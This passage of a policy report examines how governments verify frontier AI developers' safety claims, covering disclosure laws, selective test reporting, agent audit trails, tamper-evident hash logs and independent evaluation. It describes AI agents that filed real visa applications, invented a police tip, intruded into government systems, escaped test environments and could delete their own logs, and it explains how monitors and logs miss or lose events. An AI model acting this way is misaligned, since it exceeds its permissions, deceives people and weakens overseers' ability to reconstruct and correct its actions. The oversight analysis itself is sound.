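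Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify. Only staff with a specific need to know may read it, and the public records law doesn't apply to it. The duty covers only risks that meet the law's high threshold for catastrophe, so developers need not report a case where an agent enters a government portal without being told to.

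Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the disclosure duties don't entitle the state to read the full text routinely.

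The law firm DWT (2025) notes that California's transparency reports go to the public, while the EU AI Act requires similar disclosures to regulators. Under the EU code, a developer's model report should also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, which comes closest to giving a regulator the reasons for a release. European officials should therefore know more than Californian ones, but California gives more information to outside researchers, who are often the first to spot a weak test.

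### The argument for "trust but verify"

Governments rely on developers partly because they have few people who could assess advanced AI without them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. If officials had written a mandatory list of tests in 2024, it would probably have covered chatbots in detail and included very little about swarms of agents escaping from a test environment.

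*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a thirteen-author report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest defence of basing policy on disclosure. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislatures may entrench a bad policy if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check the claims, and later rules can draw on what worked.

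This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because it doesn't require companies to be especially honest. Once a developer has published a plan that the law obliges it to follow, an employee, a rival or a prosecutor can point out where its conduct departs from the plan. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Before 2026, a developer could abandon most safety promises and face only some bad press. And when several companies must explain how they handle the same danger, officials can compare the explanations and see which company has thought about it least.

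New York and Illinois have also built their AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The remaining means of verification are mainly enforcement by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and some protection for employees who speak up. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

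Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers call SB 53 a first step and say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of them has since joined Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the developers' filings, and a member of their advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These jobs lend some support to their point that expertise is scarce, but they also show how few people are fully independent of the arrangement the report defends.

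### Selective reporting and changing measures

A developer can mislead a reviewer without publishing a false number. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of test runs, and the developer measures this under five equally reasonable set-ups, with 200 runs each. The five results will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest, that figure will on average be about 7.5 percent. The reader sees a genuine measurement from an adequate sample and underestimates the problem by about a quarter. Only the other four results would reveal this, and nobody outside the company knows they exist.

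The remedy is for the developer to register its tests before running them and then account for each one. Preregistration works in medicine largely because someone outside the trial keeps the register, and SB 53 provides for nothing similar.

Models are also hard to compare because developers replace their tests, for the good reason that models come to solve them or learn to recognise them. A fall from 6 percent on last year's test to 2 percent on this year's may reflect a safer model or an easier test. Someone has to run both tests on both models to find out which. The developer can do this easily because it still has the old model, while outsiders may have lost access to it.

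Developers can also change their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks there, and said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 would now require the company to publish its reasons for a material change, which is an improvement, but it can still make the change.

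Even a clear duty to follow a framework depends on how clearly the company wrote the framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, calling the wording ambiguous and saying that the safeguards applied only when such ability was combined with long-range autonomy, which it did not think the model had. Whoever was right, OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, and supplied the evidence on whether the model met it.

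### What studies of disclosure have found

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose, led from Stanford, found that developers' average score had dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The index had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the drop partly reflects a harder test, but these changes don't explain the gap between IBM and the rest.

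An August 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The study relied on public information, so a company that scored zero may protect its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. A government with only public information could not distinguish that company from one with almost no security.

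The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 AI agent products and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Many of these products run on another company's model. That model's system card often isn't enough, because the tools and permissions around a model determine much of what an agent can do, but the makers of these products may assume that it is.

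All three studies measure whether information is public, but none could verify whether it is true. They also mostly describe the period before SB 53 took effect, so they are better evidence about voluntary disclosure than about disclosure under the law. California's legislators similarly found, in the act itself, that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

### Incentives, and access that can stop

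Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting internal test results candidly, just as it does with incidents. A detailed test report can also help rivals or delay a product. A developer can avoid these problems by not assessing a risk at all, which leaves it with no assessment to summarise. CNAS expected voluntary sharing with the federal government to become insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency, and advised officials to plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case that happened.

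Britain learned in September 2026 that a third party can interrupt the arrangement even when the developer is willing. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Politico report, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

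*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. It concludes that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and that changing this would require legislation. Even a 17-day interruption can matter, because if a model is released during it, AISI can still study the public version but has lost the chance to influence what the company releases.

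### Powers to demand evidence

The European Commission has the broadest power in force. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate or it suspects a serious risk. It can demand technical access for an evaluation, including source code, and appoint independent experts. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

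The power is limited because the Commission has to specify what it wants, and it may not ask for a test it has never heard of. The Act also exempts research and testing, so it is unclear how far the power covers models still in development. Training failures and unreleased models are the most likely to fall outside it, and they are two of the things regulators know least about.

In the United States the nearest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena gives the FTC access to the internal files that a system card summarises, so it can compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers knew. But the power is designed for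 investigating possible violations, and most of what it produces stays confidential unless a case follows. It also works best against companies that have made specific claims, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure put forward in September that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. Failing to make a required disclosure would then also be a violation.

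Employees can tell a government about things it doesn't know to ask for, such as an unpublished test or an overruled objection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

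California's AI whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, as well as engineers who discover the same danger while working on something else. An older state law protects employees more generally when they report a violation of law, so the gap mainly concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the problem to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The AI law also doesn't protect reports to AISI or the AI Office, even though both examine the same companies' models. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

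### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would give the federal government more direct powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

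Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would change incentives more than any reporting duty could, because a company that withheld evidence would delay its own product. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. With a published procedure, developers would at least know what they had to prove. But approval at release would come late if the company had already been using the model internally for months.

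The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would address that problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They could in principle observe internal use, failed training runs and the arguments before a release, none of which a finished document reliably conveys. Banking and nuclear regulators have long used resident examiners, and have long worried that the examiners will adopt the views of the companies they oversee. The government may also struggle to find evaluators, since it has few qualified people now. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

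The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and the version revised by Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bill, introduced in July by Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That design is close to SB 53 with the audits restored. It would improve the documents but would not place officials where the events happen.

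### The House of Commons report

The British Parliament took up the same questions in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. This was a crude method of verification, but no company document could have replaced it, because the former employees had seen the decisions and no longer answered to the companies.

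The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It praises AISI's work and lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. One is the lack of any statutory power to access models. Another is the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release", meaning no law makes a developer show a model is safe before putting it on the market. The report lists independent verification of companies' claims, protection for whistleblowers and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps.

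The committee was right to separate access from evidence, because AISI needs both. With only a right of access, AISI would have to discover each danger itself in the time left before release, without knowing what the developer's own tests had found. A right to documents alone would let it read the developer's case but not run tests to challenge it. The report adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

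The MPs recommend closing all ten gaps, and propose combining targeted legislation with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. They also acknowledge that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction, which a British statute can't change. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but if the US government again asked a company to hold a model back, the company might launch in Britain later.

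In an earlier reply to another Commons committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. On 23 September 2026, the day before the news of the White House request, the AI minister wrote to the business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Burnham spoke to MPs twelve days after the committee's report and described his remarks as "the start of a new conversation about AI".

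## Logs and audit trails built by the developer

A legal power to demand records is of little use if the developer never made them. In slides on NIST's website, Amazon Web Services (2026) said that when an AI system goes wrong, its customers tend to lack logs of prompts and answers, a history of model versions, and traces of their agents' decisions. The company warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." This advice is sound, although Amazon sells logging services and stands to gain from it.

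Missing records do more damage in AI than in ordinary software because investigators often can't recreate the event. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives two reasons. A model's behaviour depends partly on chance, so running it again may not produce the same action, and the cause may lie in the model, its data or an external service. The book adds that a company that can stop its AI but can't see what went wrong tends to shut down more than it needs to. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep good logs, as well as a legal one.

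### What the trail has to contain

The minimum set of logs listed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls, and queries to any document store the AI can search. A reviewer needs more than these to reconstruct what an agent did. The table shows what a reviewer could learn from each kind of record about the 20 visa applications that Claude filed on a live State Department website.

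| Record | What it holds | What it could show about the visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model and the version of the software around it | Whether one model filed both the May application and the August ones |
| Instructions | The task, any standing rules, and everything the agent read along the way | Whether anyone had told Claude to use only the practice form |
| Tool calls | Each request to a browser or other program, and what came back | How the practice form failed and what Claude tried next |
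| Outputs | The text the model produced, including any written reasoning | Whether Claude noted that the second form was real |
| Network activity | Outside addresses contacted, with times and amounts of data | When the traffic went to the State Department |
| Identity | A separate identifier for each agent, who or what started it, and the account it used | Which runs produced which applications |
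| Human approvals | Who approved an action and what they saw when they did | Whether a person looked at any form before Claude sent it |
| Changes to settings | Permissions, filters and network rules, with the time and author of each change | Why a test environment could reach a live government website |

No single type of record is enough to identify every incident. The NSA (2026) gives three examples of control incidents: unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and breaking into a system through a vulnerability. A network log would show signs of all three, but it would show Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police as an ordinary visit to a public website. Only the model's output would reveal that it had invented a sighting.

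The instructions can take up the most space because they include the agent's whole context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. Suppose the context grows steadily to 800 kilobytes over 1,000 steps. Saving the whole context at every step takes about 400 megabytes for one run, while saving only the new text takes 800 kilobytes, or 500 times less. Saving only the new text works only if the log also records when the software dropped or summarised older text, because otherwise the reviewer will reconstruct a context that the model never had.

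Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, lists three things that ordinary logs don't show: what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. The records in the table can show the first and third, but the reason for picking a tool is harder to establish. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers should keep that text, but it may leave out what actually led to the choice.

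### An entry's path from capture to retrieval

The harness, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, usually records the log entry. Darinor recommends recording there because the harness handles every context before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs. But the harness can't record actions that bypass it. If an agent starts a program that then acts by itself, the harness may log only the launch. A second recorder on the network captures some of what the harness misses, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway.

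A log entry can also be misleading from the start. According to Forensic Focus' *DFIR News, 28 Sep 2026* (2026), the main audit log of Microsoft 365, the office software, recorded file downloads under the label "FileAccessed", so an investigator who searched for downloads would have missed data that someone extracted through one of Microsoft's programming interfaces.

The federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the developer discards after one run, which makes it harder for an agent to leave anything behind for later. Discarding a machine also destroys any log still on it, so the harness has to send each entry to separate storage as it writes it. Logging can also fail, and the missing entries then look the same as an agent doing nothing. One remedy is to write a routine entry every minute, so that a gap shows when logging stopped. CISA's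 general logging guidance, described in Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, likewise has organisations check whether they would notice if their logging had degraded.

Agents may be able to delete files, including logs of their own actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May with CISA and other partner agencies, covers accountability as one of the risks of using agents. According to the blog jcmunera, it recommends isolating agents where they can't write to logs and quarantining requests to delete logs. An engineer with an administrator's password could still tamper with the logs.

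Finally, someone has to find the right entry among billions and understand it. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists "obscure event records" among the risks of agents. Small inconsistencies between logs can also cause confusion. If the harness's clock runs two minutes behind the gateway's, the agent's commands will seem to come two minutes before the connections they opened, and another agent's command may look like the cause.

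Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is so much data. The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI alone for this. METR also reported in October that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

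A monitoring failure is easier to repair than a capture failure, because no later search can find an event that was never recorded. If the monitor misses an event that the log contains, investigators can search the log again with better tools or a better idea of what to look for. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion this way, weeks after it happened.

### How long developers keep logs

That second search is possible only while the log exists. OpenAI keeps data from its API, the service through which businesses use its models, for 30 days by default and not at all under some contracts, according to Darinor. It evidently kept records of its own internal agents for longer, since it reconstructed the June intrusion in August.

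Other rules set longer retention periods. The security standard for North American power grids requires operators to keep event logs for at least 90 days where technically feasible, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-007-6 4.3*. The EU AI Act requires six months' retention for the logs of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring.

| Rule or practice | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
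| OpenAI's default for API customers | Data from customers' use of its models | 30 days, or zero under some contracts |
| North American power-grid standard | Security event logs | At least 90 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs that the system generates automatically | At least six months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Documentation of serious incidents | At least five years |

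Developers need to keep logs for longer than it takes to notice an incident. Noticing took up to 54 days for the Medicare intrusion, about ten weeks for the false police tip, and two to three months for Gemini's break-ins. If these developers had deleted their logs after 30 days, they would have lost the original records of all three events. Keeping logs for 90 days would have preserved the records of two events and probably the third, and keeping them for six months would have preserved all three.

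The EU code's five-year retention requirement doesn't solve this problem because it applies to documentation of a serious incident, which a developer can't start writing until it knows something happened. By then, the developer may already have deleted the raw logs.

Keeping full agent logs for years is risky because they contain personal data, customers' secrets and sometimes working attack code, which makes a large archive a target. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full text for about six months and the much smaller records (versions, identities, network addresses and settings) for several years. When anyone suspects an incident, the developer would suspend deletion for every run that might be connected.

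### How a tamper-evident log works

A retention rule stops a developer from deleting its log but not from editing it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable by linking the entries with hashes, the short strings that change completely when anyone alters the text behind them. Each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function, entry(i) is the record at position i, and h(i−1) is the hash at the previous position. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as zero. Because each hash feeds into the next, changing one entry changes every hash from that point on.

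Real hashes are too laborious to work out by hand, but a toy function shows how the links work. Multiply the entry by 37, add 11 times the previous hash, and keep the last three digits. Suppose the log records how many files an agent downloaded in each of three hours:

- Hour 1, 12 files: 12 × 37 + 0 × 11 = 444, so the hash is 444.
- Hour 2, 340 files: 340 × 37 + 444 × 11 = 17,464, so the hash is 464.
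- Hour 3, 5 files: 5 × 37 + 464 × 11 = 5,289, so the hash is 289.

The developer sends the latest hash, 289, to an outsider, such as a regulator. A month later, an employee changes the number of files in the second entry from 340 to 34. Anyone who checked the log would see that this entry no longer produces the hash 464, so the employee recalculates that hash and all the later ones.

| Hour | Original entry | Original hash | Edited entry | Recalculated hash |
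|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
| 2 | 340 | 464 | 34 | 142 |
| 3 | 5 | 289 | 5 | 747 |

The edited log is consistent, so a reviewer who had only the log would find nothing wrong with it. The regulator can detect the change because the log's final hash is 747 and the regulator holds 289. It can tell from that one hash that someone changed the log, but not where. If it had received all three hashes, it could see that the first mismatch is in hour 2.

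The toy function is easy to cheat. An employee could replace 340 with 1,340, for example, and the hash would still be 464. A real function such as SHA-256 rules out these substitutions in practice.

SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their records, or could say only that they had found no evidence of tampering. A developer that keeps both the log and all the hashes can say only that it has found no evidence. If it sends its hashes elsewhere, it can prove that an entry hasn't changed since the next hash was sent. It can still rewrite anything newer than the last hash it sent, so it should send them often. Frequent hashes need little storage, since a SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and a year of hourly hashes comes to about 280 kilobytes.

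If a dishonest developer kept two versions of its log and gave a different hash to each of two agencies, the agencies would discover this by comparing hashes. Privacy law may require a developer to delete someone's personal data from the log. If the chain uses a hash of each entry instead of its text, the developer can delete the text and keep the hash. The rest of the chain can still be verified, and the deletion is visible.

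Simple hash chains are also slow to check. To check an early entry against the latest hash, the reviewer has to recalculate every hash after it. A hash tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. Checking one entry out of a billion then takes about 30 hashes. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, uses hash trees.

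### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the log after the developer lodged the hash, but not that the log contains every event. In the example, the harness might have failed to record the agent's download of the 340 files in hour 2. The log would then contain only the entries for 12 and 5, and the final hash would be 069, which is as valid as 289. Numbering the entries would reveal any that were lost after being numbered, but not events for which the software never created an entry.

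A matching hash also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness had miscounted and recorded 34 files from the start, the developer would have lodged 747, and every later check would have confirmed the wrong figure. The hash of a mislabelled entry in Microsoft's log would also match.

The log may also leave out whole systems. A developer could link all the entries from its main agent platform but have no comparable record of a research cluster or a contractor's test environment. Gemini's break-ins happened during a contractor's test, so even a perfect log of Google's own systems might not have included them. Before relying on a log, a reviewer needs a list of every place where the developer's agents run, which can't be worked out from the hashes.

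### What American and European rules ask of logs

The federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary. Its fourth practice is validating and securing monitors, and its fifth is collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. According to Hoefer's summary, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause. They should also write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

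"Tamper-resistant" usually means that a log is hard to change, while "tamper-evident" means that others can detect a change. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, calls for centralised, tamper-resistant logging of events, activities and changes in *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026). Tamper-evident logs are more useful when a government is reviewing the developer itself, because a tamper-resistant log can still depend on trust in the developer's staff. For example, if only two of the developer's administrators can open a locked archive, the reviewer has to trust those two people.

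Much of the technical detail is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin about a workshop held in May, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. The international guidance from May is aimed at organisations that adopt agents. According to Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), it calls for them to keep detailed logs of agents' decisions and actions. TechInformed reports that it also calls for logs of tool use that people can read.

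The EU AI Act's binding rules on logs apply to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but not their contents. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

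For general-purpose models, the Act doesn't specify what agents' logs must contain. When the Commission uses its power to demand documents, what it receives will therefore depend on what the developer chose to record.

Under Article 73(6) of the Act, which also covers high-risk systems, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Standard Intelligence's *Incident Response* advises companies to record the model version and configuration before they roll anything back, unless the system is actively causing harm. A similar rule for general-purpose models would be valuable, because a developer whose agent has just escaped will want to change its instructions, permissions and network rules at once, and an investigator needs to see those settings. In most cases, the developer could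 contain the agent and preserve the evidence by stopping the agent and copying its settings before changing them.

### GovAI on preservation and attribution

GovAI notes that the investigations into some of this year's incidents were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered. It recommends a legal list of data that developers must preserve, which would at least ensure that the records exist when an investigator with broader powers asks for them. The list would also make logs from different developers easier to compare, and a developer that had deleted something on it would have to explain why.

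GovAI also asks for more reliable agent attribution, which means establishing which agent took an action and who was responsible for it. Inside a company, this requires a separate identity for every agent. If 50 agents share one account, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them acted. Agents also often start other agents, so the log should record which agent or person started each one. An investigator can then trace an action back to a human decision.

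Attribution is harder for a victim because its logs usually show only an internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Epoch AI knew which testing firm had run the agents that targeted its website, but had not verified whose model they used.

Developers can cryptographically sign their agents' web requests so that any website can check where a request came from. OpenAI already does this for ChatGPT's agent. If a monitored gateway adds the signature, the agent can't remove it, and nobody else can forge it to shift the blame. But an agent that bypasses the gateway will leave no signature, and attribution matters most in those cases.

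Developers could be required to keep records of which agent used which internet address at what time, and to identify the agent when a victim or a national cyber agency supplied an address and a time. This would be less ambitious than publicly labelling all traffic, but it would cover more cases and better protect ordinary users' privacy. It would still work only if the victim noticed the intrusion and the developer's records were complete.

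### The comparison with flight recorders

Airliners have had a similar arrangement for decades. Private companies build the flight recorders, and airlines buy and maintain them, but aviation authorities decide what they must record and what they must survive. American rules list 88 kinds of measurement for most airliners built since 2002, including airspeed, altitude and the positions of the controls. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator, takes the recorders to its own laboratory and reads them.

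The developer of an AI agent currently does nearly all of the logging and review. It decides what to record, builds the recorder, keeps the data, and reads it after an incident. A government can split these jobs among different parties without building the recorders itself, as happens in aviation.

Flight recorders can also lose evidence by recording over it or by stopping too early. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The plane landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the crew's conversation from the emergency. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. In December 2024 both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea, and investigators had to rely on other evidence for those minutes.

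Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent might interfere with its recorder. An agent's log is also full of other people's words and secrets, whereas a flight recorder mostly stores numbers. Cockpit voice recordings raise the same privacy concern, and American law bars the safety board from releasing the audio to the public. The most important difference is that everyone knows when a plane has crashed, so investigators know which recorder to read and roughly which minutes matter. An agent can break into a government server without anyone noticing. Independent reviewers therefore need to check AI logs routinely as well as after incidents.

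### When a reviewer can rely on the trail

A reviewer can rely heavily on a developer's audit trail if four conditions hold. The first is that someone other than the developer has written or approved a fixed specification of which events the log covers, what each entry contains and how long the developer keeps it. Without this specification, the reviewer can't tell whether a record is missing by design, by accident or because someone deleted it.

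The developer also has to send its hashes to an outsider on a schedule, starting before the period under review. Hashes sent after an incident can only help detect changes made to the log after that point. The outsider doesn't need to see the log.

Neither of these shows that the log is complete or true, so the reviewer has to compare it with records that the developer doesn't control. Cloud providers have bills and network records, websites have their own access logs, and victims have evidence of intrusions. Suppose a network provider recorded many connections from a developer's test machines, and the reviewer picks 300 at random and finds 282 of them in the developer's log. The log then contains about 94 percent of such connections, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 91 to 97 percent. If the 18 missing connections are scattered across machines, the logging software is probably losing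 entries, but if 17 come from one group of machines, the log probably leaves out a whole system.

The last condition is a test, run inside the developer's network, of whether the logs are complete, because outside records can't show what an agent did there. The test uses staged actions, like the tests of monitoring, but the reviewer asks for the records of those actions instead of counting alarms, since an action can be logged even if no monitor flagged it. The test should include contractors' systems and research clusters, where gaps are most likely. The people running it need to be independent of the developer. Otherwise the developer will be testing systems it already knows work.

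As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the EU or the UK imposes all four conditions on frontier developers. A log that meets none of them can still be useful when it contains evidence against the company that kept it. If a developer's own records show that its agent entered a government portal in June, reviewers have little reason to doubt them, because the developer had no motive to invent the intrusion. A log that shows no incidents is less credible until someone has tested what it would have captured.

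## How reviewers check evidence independently

An outsider can check a developer's evidence in six main ways, from reading its published report to working inside the company. Stronger checks need more access, time and skill. The times in the table are rough estimates for one model.

| Check | Access | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | The document | Days | Enough experience of testing to notice what is missing |
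| Rerunning its tests | The model, the test questions and the exact settings | Days to weeks | Software engineering |
| Running new tests through ordinary access | The public model | Weeks, plus months to write good questions | Test design and knowledge of the subject, such as hacking or chemistry |
| Testing with safeguards off, or with internal access | A special version of the model, or a view of its internal workings | Weeks to months | The same, plus secure facilities |
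| Inspecting records and interviewing staff | Logs, internal documents and employees | Months | Investigators who can read agents' logs |
| Placing evaluators inside the company | Systems, meetings and unreleased models | Permanent | Senior people who can do most of the above |

### Reading a report and rerunning its tests

Reviewers can find omissions by reading a report, but they can't confirm that its numbers are right. Just by reading the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the forum user cheema (2026) found, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the card covers how often the model treated its situation as a test but gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

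Some omissions are larger. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai published no benchmark results for its model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. (CAISI is CAISSI's former name.)

Rerunning a published test can confirm the score, but only if the reviewer recreates the developer's conditions. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how much those conditions matter. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 solved 57.7 percent of the problems in this programming test. CAIS measured 50.5 percent when the model worked through a general-purpose agent program, and 54.7 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own program. For the smallest version of the model, OpenAI had reported 52.4 percent, while CAIS measured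 37.4 percent with the general-purpose program and 52.1 percent with Codex. A reviewer who used only the general-purpose program could have wrongly suspected OpenAI of inflating the smallest model's score by 15 points.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI reran the tests behind two of Z.ai's published results, mainly to check that its own set-up worked. A matching score suggests that the developer reported the test honestly, but it doesn't show whether the developer chose the test because its model did well on it.

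### New tests through ordinary access

New questions address that problem. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone may download. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models released about two months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI committed in advance to the nine tests it used, so it couldn't pick tests based on the results. Six of them show where the two accounts differ.

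| Test | Subject | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% |
| PortBench | Programming | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | A few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% |

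Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which might explain why DeepSeek did better on the public programming test than on the hidden one. But the model also trailed on the public hacking test, which DeepSeek's own report left out, so the company's choice of tests probably mattered too.

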